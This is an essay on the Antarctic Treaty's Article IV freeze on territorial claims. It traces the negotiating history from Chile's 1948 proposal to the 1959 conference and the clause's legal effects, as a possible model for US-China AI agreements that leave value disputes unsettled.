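# The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on sovereignty claims as a model for setting aside value disputes in AI agreements

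## What was in dispute in Antarctica, and why compare it with AI?

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. It covers the region south of 60° South, reserves it for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, protects freedom of research, and lets governments inspect one another's stations. Seven of the twelve signatories claimed parts of the continent, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of those claims. Article IV left every government's position on ownership unchanged, without deciding who was right.

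Governments that want common rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem that seems at least somewhat similar to the Antarctic dispute. The states whose agreement matters most have opposed political ideals, and neither side is likely to persuade the other soon. Whether the Antarctic method could help them depends on what it was meant to do, and therefore on the dispute behind it.

### The claims

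Most Antarctic claims are wedges bounded by two lines of longitude that meet at the South Pole. The claims below are in order, going east from Norway's.

| Claimant state | Area claimed | Date of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 20° W to 45° E, and Peter I Island | 1939 (the island in 1931) |
| Australia | 45° E to 160° E, except the French wedge | 1933 |
| France | 136° E to 142° E | landing in 1840 |
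| New Zealand | 160° E to 150° W | 1923 |
| None | 150° W to 90° W | – |
| Chile | 90° W to 53° W | 1940 |
| Argentina | 74° W to 25° W | 1942, extended in 1946 |
| United Kingdom | 80° W to 20° W | 1908, redrawn in 1917 |

No state has ever claimed the large sector between 90° and 150° West. The disputed claims lay east of it, south of the Americas. The British government pointed out in an application printed in the International Court of Justice's *Antarctica Cases* (1955) that Argentina's entire claim fell inside Britain's. Britain's dispute with Chile covered 53° to 80° West, according to an order of the International Court of Justice (1956). All three states therefore claimed the area between 53° and 74° West, which contains most of the Antarctic Peninsula, the long arm of land that reaches towards South America.

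Each government argued that the land was already its own. Britain pointed to landings by its sailors between 1775 and 1843, to the whaling licences it had sold, and to the magistrate it had sent to Deception Island every summer from 1910 to 1930. Argentina and Chile said they had inherited their rights from the Spanish Empire, and Argentina had run a weather station in the South Orkney Islands since 1904. In February 1948 the Chilean president, Gabriel González Videla, went south to inaugurate a base. He was the first head of state to visit Antarctica, according to *Frozen Empires* (Howkins, 2008), a history of the three-way dispute. On his return he attacked the British claims as relics of colonialism.

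Some of the ways Argentina and Britain then asserted their claims look farcical. In 1942 the crew of an Argentine naval ship painted the national colours on the walls of an abandoned whaling factory on Deception Island. A British warship's crew removed them in January 1943, and the Argentine ship's crew later returned and repainted them. Britain also swore in magistrates and issued postage stamps for islands with no inhabitants.

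Governments had a legal reason to act this way. In earlier disputes over remote territory, courts had given most weight to the actual exercise of state authority, and Britain based its application on those rulings. A government that did nothing in Antarctica therefore risked weakening its title, while almost any activity, even running a weather station, might strengthen it. Britain also argued in its application that recent activity should count for little, because a court should judge the parties' rights as they stood when the dispute took shape, in the 1920s or 1930s. But no court had yet accepted that argument for Antarctica, so Britain kept building bases.

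### Two powers with no claims

The United States had explored much of Antarctica but claimed none of it. In 1924 Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, took the position that a state could not gain title by discovery alone but had to settle the land, which was impossible in Antarctica. According to *The ‘open door’ into Antarctica*, this doctrine served American interests well, because refusing to recognise other countries' borders kept the whole continent open to Americans. *Bungled publicity*, a study of the policy between 1946 and 1961, reports that many senators opposed the doctrine because they knew that American explorers had covered more ground than those of all seven claimant states combined.

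A state could also hold off on making a claim while keeping the option to make one later. Its *basis of claim* was the past discovery or activity on which it could found such a claim. When the explorer Finn Ronne asked for US government support in 1953, Bonbright passed on a staff paper in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*. The paper found that the benefits of supporting him lay mainly in the "maintenance and strengthening of the bases for possible U.S. claims", with scientific knowledge second. It also mentions that the State Department had decided a year earlier in favour of announcing an official claim soon. The department never announced one.

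The Soviet Union later took a similar position. From 1948 the United States had been discussing the future of Antarctica with the seven claimant states, without Soviet participation. The Soviet government objected in June 1950, in a note reprinted as *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950*. It cited the Russian navigators Bellingshausen and Lazarev as the first to reach Antarctic shores, mentioned its whaling fleets, and refused to recognise as legal any settlement made without it. It made no territorial claim, but by the time of the treaty both superpowers had reserved the right to make claims in future.

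Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union badly wanted Antarctica for its own sake. The historian Peter Beck argues that each bloc wanted to deny the other an advantage there more than it wanted to put weapons on the ice. In *Fifty years on*, he describes their refusal to recognize territorial claims as a complication on top of the claimants' own disputes, and that seems right. Even if Britain, Argentina and Chile had agreed on a border, the two superpowers would still not have recognized it.

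### Hope Bay and The Hague

The claimants' dispute could turn dangerous. Britain had a base at Hope Bay, on the northern tip of the Peninsula, until it burned down in 1948. Early in 1952 a British party sailed back to rebuild it and found Argentines putting up huts 400 yards from the old site. Howkins reconstructs the confrontation from telegrams. Sir Miles Clifford, the governor of the Falkland Islands, ordered the party to carry on building. On 1 February the Argentines fired bursts from a machine gun over the heads of the unarmed British, surrounded them with rifles, and ordered them into a launch at pistol point. Clifford cabled London that this "presumably constitutes act of war".

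Neither government wanted a conflict. The Argentine foreign ministry contacted the British embassy almost at once and said that its commander had followed his instructions too literally. The embassy believed this, but Clifford did not, and he sailed south on a frigate, HMS *Burghead Bay*. The British party rebuilt its hut under the ship's protection, and the two parties spent the winter as neighbours. In its formal reply to the British protest, Argentina said it was confident that nothing of the kind would happen again and repeated its claim to the territory, according to a minister's summary in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 3 March 1952).

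Britain, Argentina and Chile already had an arrangement to prevent naval clashes. Each had told the others that it foresaw no need to send warships south of 60° South that season, apart from customary movements. The text, printed in Hansard for 3 December 1951, does not address sovereignty, which is presumably why all three could accept it. It also does not cover armed men ashore. A year after Hope Bay, British marines landed on Deception Island, destroyed an Argentine and a Chilean base, and took two Argentine sailors prisoner.

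Britain then turned to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, and on 4 May 1955 filed separate cases against Argentina and Chile. By then it could list more than a dozen Argentine posts on land it considered British. The court can decide a dispute only if both sides accept its authority, and neither Argentina nor Chile had. Chile replied in July that the court had no jurisdiction, Argentina refused in August to accept it, and on 16 March 1956 the court struck both cases from its list without considering who had the better title, as recounted in the court's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Chile)*.

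These disputes were unresolved when the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of research on the earth, the oceans and the atmosphere, began in July 1957. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked in Antarctica as part of the programme, which ran until December 1958. Their scientists cooperated while their governments continued to disagree about sovereignty over the land. The same twelve countries later negotiated the treaty.

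### What it means to set a dispute aside

*Bracketing* means agreeing to act together while leaving a dispute undecided and every party's position on it intact. Suppose two neighbours each believe they own the strip of ground between their houses, and the drain underneath it blocks. They split the plumber's bill and agree in writing that paying it proves nothing about who owns the strip. Without that agreement, the payment could later be used as evidence of ownership, on the grounds that nobody pays for a drain on someone else's land.

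A *modus vivendi* is an arrangement that rivals accept because it serves their interests, even though they don't share principles. Chilean diplomats used the phrase for their own proposal on Antarctica around 1950. It also fits the treaty, at least by the account of John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years. Heap denied that the negotiators were altruists and wrote, in a passage that Beck quotes, that "what they all variously stood to lose without it made the exercise worthwhile".

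A *conduct rule* is an obligation about what parties do, stated without the reasons for it. A speed limit is one example, since a driver who worries about children and a driver who worries about fines can both obey it. The warship arrangement was also a conduct rule, and Hope Bay exposed the usual weakness of such rules, which is that they cover only the conduct their drafters thought to include.

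The Antarctic dispute was about territory, whereas a *value dispute* is a disagreement about political ideals, such as free speech, state authority or individual rights. For example, one parent on a school committee may think pupils should be free to attack the headteacher in the school paper, while another thinks this undermines proper authority. They could argue about this for years and still vote together to keep the fire doors clear.

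### The question for AI

The United States and China are the world's leading AI powers, and *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls cooperation between them crucial. Their governments hold very different views on what citizens may say, what rights people have against the state, and how much the state should control. These differences carry over into AI policy. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), official statements from the two countries conflict over which values AI rules should reflect and how large a role bodies like the United Nations should have.

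Still, there are outcomes that both governments want to avoid, even if they disagree about free speech. The Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, has urged them to share their concerns about humans losing control of the most advanced AI models. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* compares this to the Cold War, when enemies could agree that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be a catastrophe for both.

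The question is whether states with opposed political values could set them aside, as the signatories in Washington set aside sovereignty, and agree on rules of conduct to prevent disasters that both sides fear. One reason to doubt this is that a disagreement about the proper role of the state, unlike a claim to land, has no boundaries that a surveyor can mark on a chart.

Few writers seem to have looked to Antarctica for an answer. The standard comparison is with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on topics from the secrecy of the early bomb projects to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because she searched specifically for nuclear comparisons, her count doesn't show what share of the whole literature they make up. But she judges that nuclear models appear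 dominant in AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. The other precedents she mentions include civil aviation, climate science, the physics laboratory CERN and financial standard-setting, but not the Antarctic Treaty.

Other writers look beyond nuclear weapons for a comparison. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint research effort modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where scientists from both Cold War blocs worked together. That model is close in spirit to the Antarctic Treaty, but it is designed for shared research and has no way of handling a dispute. Detailed comparisons between AI and the Antarctic Treaty are hard to find, so most of the argument has to come from the Antarctic record itself.

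American and Soviet negotiators limited their missiles without settling the argument between capitalism and communism. They needed no special clause to do this, because counting missiles conceded nothing about private property. Antarctica adds a case in which practical work could affect the dispute. Building a hut, issuing a stamp or tolerating a foreign base could later be used as evidence of who owned the territory, so governments had a reason to fear cooperation itself.

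Some cooperation on AI is like the missile count. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, which the American and Chinese presidents both endorsed in 2024, commits nobody to a view about censorship. A common standard for what an AI system must refuse to say would be different, because others could cite a government's signature as an admission about free speech. The Antarctic precedent might help with agreements of this second kind.

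## How did rival governments agree to leave the claims unsettled?

Chile suggested freezing the Antarctic claims in October 1948, eleven years before the treaty, when it turned down an American plan that would have required much more.

### The American plan and Chile's answer

The United States wanted to internationalise Antarctica. Early in 1948 the State Department drafted a trusteeship, in which governments would run the continent under UN supervision. According to *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963), a talk by a State Department official, Britain preferred a condominium, which is joint ownership by several states, and the Americans changed their plan to match. On 9 August the United States proposed to all seven claimant states that it make a claim of its own, to put itself on an equal footing with them. The eight governments would then merge their claims and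 run Antarctica as a single territory, without the Soviet Union.

Some claimants were willing to accept the plan. Douglas (1948), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, reported from London in November that Australia and New Zealand had agreed to Britain's accepting it. Chile had already refused. Its foreign minister, Germán Riesco, said that no Chilean government could abandon the claim "without serious collision with public opinion", in the words of Bowers (1948), in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*. The Chileans also cited Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago, as a failed condominium. It had gone to Norway, and they thought Chile stood in the same relation to its part of Antarctica as Norway did to Spitsbergen. The comparison was a somewhat weak argument against condominiums, but it restated Chile's claim well.

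Chile instead proposed a smaller plan, under which interested governments would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions south of 60° South could not strengthen anyone's future claim. The plan would last five or more years while governments looked for a final solution. American officials called it a *modus vivendi* and summarised it as a freeze on legal rights and interests for five or ten years.

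Washington's proposed condominium would have ended the dispute, but only if each claimant gave up sole title to its own wedge of Antarctica in exchange for a share in the whole. Chile's proposed declaration would have left the dispute unsettled but removed the legal reward for building. If new activity couldn't strengthen a claim, a government could tolerate its rival's hut and would have less reason to build one of its own.

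As Reynolds remembered it, the Chilean plan also called for the United States to make a claim and for all the governments to recognise one another's claims. But he was speaking fifteen years later, and neither point appears in the ambassador's 1948 telegram.

In November 1948, Chile pressed for a ban on new Antarctic posts, to go with the promise by Britain, Argentina and Chile not to send warships south. A Foreign Office official named Shuckburgh told the American embassy that Britain was "completely unwilling" to accept a ban because it might seem to recognise the existing Argentine and Chilean posts as legal. The worry was reasonable, since a government that agrees to leave things as they are can appear to accept that they are lawful, unless the agreement explicitly rules this out. The United States would not comment on new bases, as Lovett (1948) explained in *The Acting Secretary of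 State to the Embassy in Chile*, but it offered a separate statement that it had no plans to send ships that season.

By late 1949 the State Department had come to favor Chile's approach, and in January 1950 it gave the Chilean embassy a redraft. The Americans had removed whaling, which they thought belonged under the whaling convention, and they hoped Chile would present the redraft to the other governments as its own proposal. They had already shown their draft to the British and changed it to meet their comments, but Hulley (1950) wrote in *Memorandum by the Officer in Charge of British Commonwealth* that "this should not be mentioned to the Chileans."

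Officials then redrafted the plan many times and took it up again in earnest after the clashes at Hope Bay and Deception Island, but Reynolds says nothing came of it. He doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that everyone in these talks was on the same side in the Cold War, so delay led to little more than an occasional scuffle.

### Eighteen months in which science did not count

That changed when Soviet expeditions reached Antarctica in late 1955 to prepare for the International Geophysical Year. By February 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases there and was building another, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). Only the American operation was larger, and all the Soviet bases were in the sector Australia claimed.

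Governments tolerated this because they had an understanding that scientific work during the Year would not affect anyone's claim. The planners, who met under a French chairman, Georges Laclavère, tried to spread the stations evenly across the continent. The Americans put one at the South Pole, where most of the wedge-shaped claims meet, which would have provoked several governments at another time.

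The understanding was not legally binding, and officials in Washington did not entirely trust it. In January 1958 Robert Murphy of the State Department pointed out that the Soviet Union might announce a claim based on its work for the Year (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting*, 1958). That work was "supposed to be without political implication", but such an announcement would have caught the United States before it had decided what to claim for itself. A draft policy from May 1957, circulated by Boggs (*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, 1957), already included a warning that Soviet activity was creating a basis for claims that Western governments might find "legally difficult to refute".

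The Americans were hardly more principled. The same draft treated a US claim as only a matter of timing. It recommended waiting, because a sudden claim might wreck the cooperation among scientists, which it called "highly satisfactory". It set a target date of 1 January 1959, the day after the International Geophysical Year was to end.

The understanding restrained governments, but it had an end date, and officials in at least one country had made plans for after it expired.

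### The split in Washington

American officials disagreed about whether to claim territory and whether to let the Soviet Union into any settlement. In 1954, staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, recommended an early claim. According to Dobransky's *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, President Eisenhower thought this premature and likely to cause more problems than it solved. He was less cautious about the Soviet Union. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, asked for clearer wording to keep the Soviets out of any negotiation, and the council approved it.

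In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still wanted the United States to make a claim and exclude the Soviet Union. Admiral Arleigh Burke complained that the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, on land that New Zealand claimed, and feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot". He had a point, since spending doesn't buy title under a freeze, so the country that spends the most in Antarctica arguably gives up the most.

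But a claim would have made it much harder to get the Soviet Union to a conference. The CIA estimated in February that Moscow would probably stay away if the United States made a claim first, especially if Washington then proposed to bar further claims, but would probably come if neither country had made one. If the others set up a regime without the Soviets, they would probably ignore it and carry on. The CIA made these guesses without access to Soviet files, but the last one was easy to believe because Moscow had been ignoring the Australian claim for two years.

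John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's elder brother, sided with the Joint Chiefs when the policy review began, but he had changed his mind on both points by the time the council met to decide. According to the minutes, which the human-rights group ICAAD has put online, he said the other countries would not support excluding the Soviet Union, and he saw no way to push it out of Antarctica without force. He also said a wide American claim would immediately prompt conflicting claims. He thought the United States could get what it legitimately needed from an agreement that kept the whole area free of military bases.

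Burke objected that past U.S. negotiations with the Russians had gone badly. He expected them to twist the plan for propaganda, perhaps by proposing the same for other parts of the world. According to the minutes that ICAAD published, Eisenhower replied that Burke had not dealt with the possibility of a Soviet base, which only force could remove. Burke said he doubted that bases in Antarctica were practicable, but that doubt also weakened the military case for keeping the Soviets out.

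Dulles got his way on the Soviet Union, but not on his other idea at that meeting, a joint administration for Antarctica. He expected Chile and Argentina to resist it so strongly that the tip of the Peninsula might have to be left out. A freeze made it unnecessary to exclude the most disputed area, and the treaty covers the Peninsula along with the rest of Antarctica.

### The invitation and the secret meetings

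On 2 May 1958 the United States sent a note to the seven claimant states and to the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa, inviting them to negotiate a treaty. Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, had drafted most of the note. He had also received the Chilean ambassador in November 1948, so he had presumably known about Chile's idea for a decade.

The note, which Reynolds reproduces, proposed free scientific research and peaceful use. No government would have to renounce a claim or a historic right, nobody would gain new rights while the treaty lasted, and "the legal status quo in Antarctica would be frozen". Chile had suggested nearly the same thing in 1948. The main differences were that the freeze would last as long as the treaty and that the Soviet Union would be part of it.

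Daniels also put into the note what Reynolds considered the strongest assertion of American rights in many years, including a right to claim territory later. A freeze preserves whatever position each government holds when it begins, so a government has good reason to state its position fully beforehand, even in an appeal for cooperation. The assertion probably also reassured those in Washington who had wanted a claim.

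Representatives of the twelve governments then met about sixty times in Washington. The talks were secret, so historians have had to piece them together from sources such as Admiral George Dufek's papers, which Beck (1985) used in *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*. Reynolds calls the talks often tedious and very difficult, and says that governments frequently failed to send instructions that would have let their representatives compromise. A catalogue of South African papers at Stellenbosch University lists summaries of eleven meetings between 8 July and 27 August 1958 alone, as well as a paper dated 31 July on France's position on freezing claims.

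By the autumn of 1959 the group had draft articles on most subjects, and the conference opened on 15 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had toured the United States in September, and Western delegates found the Soviet diplomats "unusually affable", according to Americas Quarterly, though the British had more trouble with the "prickly Latins".

The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* listed the American delegation's minimum terms, including a provision "freezing" the legal status quo on rights and claims. The United States was also not to sign unless all seven claimant states and the Soviet Union signed. This in effect gave each of those eight governments a veto, and two of the claimants soon caused difficulties.

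### France and the missing paragraph

During the lunch break on the second day, the French representative told the American and Australian delegations that he had new instructions from Paris. He produced a version of Article IV, the article on claims, that mostly followed the text from the preparatory meetings but left out paragraph 1(c).

Paragraph 1(c) protected governments that recognised no claims by providing that signing the treaty would not mean recognising any claim they had not recognised before. Phleger (1959), in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, recorded the American answer that the United States was happy to protect the rights of claimant states but expected the same protection for states that rejected their claims. The United States considered such a provision essential in any treaty. The French representative agreed to take the matter up again with his government.

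Without the paragraph, the treaty would still have provided that France gave up nothing by signing. But the United States would have joined France in a treaty covering the wedge France claimed, with no statement that it still rejected that claim. A French lawyer could later have argued that the Americans had accepted the claim by their conduct. This was the same worry Britain had about a ban on new posts, except that the worried country was now the one that denied the claims.

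Phleger's memorandum does not give France's reasons. Perhaps France hoped for exactly that argument. It may also have disliked signing a document that treated rejection of French sovereignty as a respectable position. Either motive would fit the doubts France had raised about freezing claims in the summer of 1958.

The dispute was long. The State Department's *Index* to its published records lists French positions on territorial claims from the opening days of the conference until close to its end. But France gave way, and the signed treaty, in the copy held by the National Archives of Australia, includes paragraph 1(c), which protects both recognition and non-recognition of other states' claims.

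France's reasons for yielding are partly a matter of inference. Its threat to stay out mattered because the Americans had decided not to sign without France. But the Americans would not have signed without the paragraph either, and it is hard to imagine the Soviets signing, since Moscow had rejected every claim since 1939. France would then have had no treaty, two superpowers that still denied its claim, and Soviet stations not far from its wedge. It gave up very little by accepting the paragraph, because neither superpower had recognised its claim.

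### Argentina and nuclear explosions

The delegations had come to Washington expecting to ban nuclear weapons and weapons tests in Antarctica. Four days into the conference, Argentina surprised the others by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions. That would include explosions for civil purposes, such as engineering or research, an idea that some American scientists and officials then took seriously.

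The United States opposed a ban on nuclear tests in Antarctica. Moore (2008) argues in *Particular generalisation* that Washington hoped to keep the right to conduct such tests, and that American policy on Antarctica was less enlightened than people often suppose. Argentina had an obvious reason to support the ban, because it was among the countries that fallout from the far south was most likely to reach, along with Chile, Australia and New Zealand.

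By 3 November Argentina and Australia had written a compromise that would have allowed non-military explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, as long as a government first notified and consulted the others. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records the discussion that followed, in which the compromise seems to have been almost no one's first choice. Argentina itself still preferred a total ban, as did Chile. New Zealand ranked a total ban first among four options and the compromise third.

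The Soviet Union wanted to end the sentence after "Antarctica", which would have made it a total ban. It argued that the exception would undermine the article on peaceful use and complicate inspection. This seems right, since an inspector would have struggled to tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test. But the Soviets also said they could accept a treaty with no article on the subject, so they were not prepared to lose the agreement over it.

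The United States gave way on this point, and the treaty bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica as well as the disposal of radioactive waste there. Moore credits the influence of the movement against nuclear testing. The negotiating position probably mattered too. Four governments had spoken in favour of a total ban, the United States needed both Argentina and the Soviet Union to sign, and its minimum terms included nothing about nuclear explosions. France had challenged one of those terms and lost, whereas Argentina challenged something the Americans wanted but could do without.

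The Americans did get a small consolation, in that if governments ever agreed on international rules for nuclear explosions, those rules could apply in Antarctica too. At a press conference (in ICAAD's collection) a few days after the signing, a reporter suggested to Eisenhower that the ban would apply only until there was a general international agreement on such explosions.

There were also smaller disagreements. Argentina and Chile wanted the treaty to last only ten years, the upper end of what Chile had suggested in 1948. The delegations settled on a possible review after thirty years. Many people, including Daniels himself, later took this to mean that the treaty would expire in 1991, but Beck points out that it has no end date. The delegates also considered a temporary document, called a "Modus Vivendi", to cover the period before the treaty came into force. Chile, whose own plan had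 gone by that name, objected that it would amount to a provisional treaty that the Chilean parliament had never ratified.

All twelve governments signed the treaty. The State Department's *Editorial Note* in a volume of American diplomatic records mistakenly gives the number as eighteen.

### What they stood to lose

John Heap judged that the parties acted because of what they stood to lose. In 1983, in another passage that Beck quotes, he named "fear of chaos" over the claims as a main reason for the treaty. Others described the treaty in more idealistic terms. In its invitation, the United States appealed to the interests of mankind, and *The Economist* called the treaty the first truly self-denying agreement that all the nuclear powers had signed.

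The government papers mostly support Heap. Dulles told the National Security Council that the alternatives to sharing Antarctica were a scramble for claims and a Soviet presence that nobody could remove. The Soviet Union had stations on land that Australia regarded as its own, and Australia had no means of evicting them. Chile faced public anger if it gave up its claim, and Argentina worried about fallout. In July 1959, a few months before the conference, the American official Henry Dater wrote that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

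Heap slightly overstates his case when he says that the parties gained little from the treaty. American officials had put off a claim in 1957 partly to avoid spoiling the scientific cooperation, so they evidently valued it. Fear also can't be the whole explanation, because Britain, Argentina and Chile had feared a clash since 1948, and even machine-gun fire at Hope Bay had not produced a treaty. By 1958, however, the Soviet Union was in Antarctica and would not leave, which made a settlement among allies pointless. Twelve governments had also worked there side by side without harm to anyone's claim. A freeze looked safe because they had in effect already tried one.

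Beck thinks the governments were also lucky to finish the treaty when they did. In May 1960, five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations between the two countries broke down.

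## How does Article IV set the claims aside without settling them?

The official text of Article IV in *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) has fewer than 160 words. Its first paragraph deals with what a government concedes by signing, and its second with what governments do in Antarctica afterwards. Lawyers had already used the *without-prejudice clause*, which provides that joining or carrying out an agreement does not weaken anyone's position on a stated dispute. Article IV does this and also stops governments from improving their positions.

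The Soviet station at Mirny, built early in 1956 on the coast of the sector that Australia claims, is a good test case. The New Zealand newspaper the Press (1956) reported in *Antarctic Site for Soviet Observatory* that about 70 expedition members would spend the winter at the main base and that the Soviet flag would soon fly over it.

### What a signature concedes

The first protection, in paragraph 1(a), is for the claimant states. By signing, Australia did not renounce any "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty". The phrase applies whether Australia had rights, as the Australians would say, or had only made a claim, as the Soviets would say. Australia can therefore still call the land under Mirny Australian, mark it as its own on maps and pass laws for it.

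Paragraph 1(b) protects governments that had made no claim. The Soviet Union kept any basis of claim "which it may have", whether from its own activities or those of its nationals. Because of the word "may", Australia did not have to accept that Bellingshausen's voyage had given the Soviet Union any rights. It only had to accept that if such rights existed, the Soviet signature did not reduce them.

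Paragraph 1(c), which France tried to leave out, let the Soviet Union meet with Australia for decades while still denying that Australia owned any of the continent. Australia's supporters kept their position too. As of 2008, only Britain, New Zealand, France and Norway recognised the Australian claim, according to the encyclopedia entry *Australian Antarctic Territory*.

### Why a new station no longer helps

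Paragraph 1 alone would have left governments free to keep building huts to strengthen their claims. Under paragraph 2, building them brings no such benefit, because nothing anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim.

Each of those three verbs blocks an argument that a lawyer could otherwise have made from Mirny:

- The Soviet Union cannot *assert* a claim to the coast because its people have lived there for years.
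- Australia cannot *support* its own claim by arguing that the Soviets stayed only because Australia let them.
- Nobody can *deny* Australia's claim on the ground that a real owner would have thrown the Soviets out.

The last sentence of Article IV bars new claims and the enlargement of old ones. The Soviet Union therefore kept its basis of claim but could not use it to make a claim for as long as the treaty lasted. The rule also prevents any member from claiming the unclaimed sector.

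The effect on incentives is clearest from Australia's earlier behaviour, when the old rules gave it reason both to oppose the Soviet presence and to match it. In early 1957 its government opposed extending the International Geophysical Year because it did not want the Soviets to stay indefinitely, according to a secret record held by the National Archives of Australia (1957). But the head of Australia's Antarctic programme, quoted by Lynette Finch, recalled that with the Russians in Australian territory, "my fight for finance was over", because the government now felt that it had to match them.

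Under Article IV, the Soviets could stay indefinitely without their presence becoming evidence of ownership. Beck explains in *Who Owns Antarctica?* (1994) that a new base or a larger research programme cannot strengthen a claim, and that inaction or neglect cannot weaken one. The Soviet Union would therefore have gained no title to the Australian sector by building ten more stations there, even if Australia had closed all of its own, and the closures would not have weakened Australia's claim.

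Governments still have ordinary reasons to build stations, such as research, and the treaty added another. A station can't gain territory for a state that joins later, but it can earn that state a vote as a *Consultative Party*. These parties make Antarctic decisions by consensus. The original twelve members have this status permanently, but a later member has it only while it conducts substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station.

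It is not obvious when the freeze began. Beck puts it at June 1961, when the treaty came into force. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, pointed out that the scientists' informal understanding had lapsed at the end of 1958, so activity between then and the treaty's entry into force would receive "full credit" unless governments agreed otherwise. If he was right, work at Mirny did not count towards a claim in its first years, counted for the next two and a half, and has not counted since, a result that it is hard to believe anyone intended.

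A bigger uncertainty is what would happen if the treaty ended. Both sentences of paragraph 2 apply only "while the present Treaty is in force". Governments would presumably resume the argument from their positions in 1961, but a Russian lawyer might say that the rule excluding later evidence had lapsed along with the treaty, and it isn't clear what the answer would be. Article IV therefore greatly reduces the value of presence, but probably not to zero, and a cautious government has some reason to keep its stations open.

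### A crime at Mirny

A state can normally prosecute anyone who commits a crime on its territory, so a crime at Mirny would make it hard to avoid asking whose territory the station is on.

Article VIII settles jurisdiction for a few people. Inspectors, scientists on exchange between expeditions or stations, and their accompanying staff are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country. This seems to cover everything they do during the posting, on duty or off. If an American physicist on exchange at Mirny stabbed a Soviet colleague, only the United States could put him on trial.

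But most people at Mirny were Soviet citizens working at a Soviet station, and Article VIII doesn't cover them. It expressly leaves governments' positions on "jurisdiction over all other persons" as they were. If a Soviet cook had killed a Soviet mechanic, the Soviet Union would have said that its law applied to its citizens there, and it would have flown the cook home for trial. Australia would have said that the killing had happened in Australia. It still takes this view of the territory. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of the Australian Antarctic Territory* describes the territory's ordinances, including a 1993 ordinance on criminal procedure, as applying to everyone there. The Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory would hear such a case.

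The treaty requires the two governments to consult at once and look for a solution that both can accept. If they fail, they must keep trying by peaceful means, and they can go to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The United States and Britain had wanted the court to have some compulsory role, but according to Hayton the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused.

In practice, custody would decide the matter. The Soviet Union would be holding the cook, and Australia would not contest this, knowing that it did not harm its claim. The case becomes much harder if the dead man is an Australian visitor. The Australian public would then want a trial in Australia, but Article VIII would give their government only the right to be consulted. Hayton also considered a quarrel between members of two countries' teams in an area claimed by a third, and found it unclear what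 role, if any, the claimant state would have.

Australia has mostly avoided such problems by generally not applying the territory's legislation to foreigners, which is the usual practice among treaty members (Davis, *Enforcing Australian law in Antarctica*). The legislation itself can still cover them. A committee report (Australian Parliament, 1992) recorded that Australia had banned mining in its sector by foreigners as well as Australians, so the ban would apply to a Russian mining outside Mirny station.

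According to Rothwell, a lawyer at the University of Sydney, the same committee found that Australia applied virtually none of its law to foreigners in the territory, although Article VIII exempted only a few of them. The committee thought this damaged Australian sovereignty.

If Beck is right that neglect cannot weaken a claim, the committee had no legal reason to worry. However, the text has a small gap. Article VIII refers to "acts or omissions" and Article IV only to "acts or activities", so someone could argue that failing to enforce a law is an omission and can still weaken a claim. This would defeat much of the purpose of the freeze, and a court would probably reject it, but governments that have spent decades defending a claim tend to avoid that risk.

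Campaigners later challenged this tradition of restraint by trying to enforce Australian whale protection law against Japanese whalers. In *Australian Jurisdiction and Whales in Antarctica*, Anton argued that applying the law to foreigners violated international law and was a bad idea.

Beck defines sovereignty as the right of jurisdiction in a territory to the exclusion of any other state, but Australia can't exclude the Russians from Mirny or build a military base next to them, and it doesn't prosecute them. It has kept its title while agreeing not to use most of the powers that usually come with one. Van der Essen, one of the Belgian negotiators, called Article IV "an example of legal acrobatics which poorly conceal an internal contradiction", in a passage Beck quotes. The article does contain that contradiction, and it works because governments that would never have surrendered a title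 were willing to limit what they did with it.

### What the other solutions would have cost

Governments had more familiar ways to deal with a disputed territory. Applied to Mirny, they would have worked out as follows.

| Method | Australia's claim | The Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Renunciation by Australia | Australia gives it up | The Soviet Union has nothing left to dispute with Australia |
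| Court judgment | The court upholds or rejects it | The Soviet Union risks a ruling that the land is Australian |
| Partition | Australia keeps an agreed area, which the others recognise | The Soviet Union may get an area, and recognises the rest |
| Joint sovereignty | Australia exchanges it for a share of the whole | The Soviet Union gets a share, if the others admit it |
| Article IV | No change | No change |

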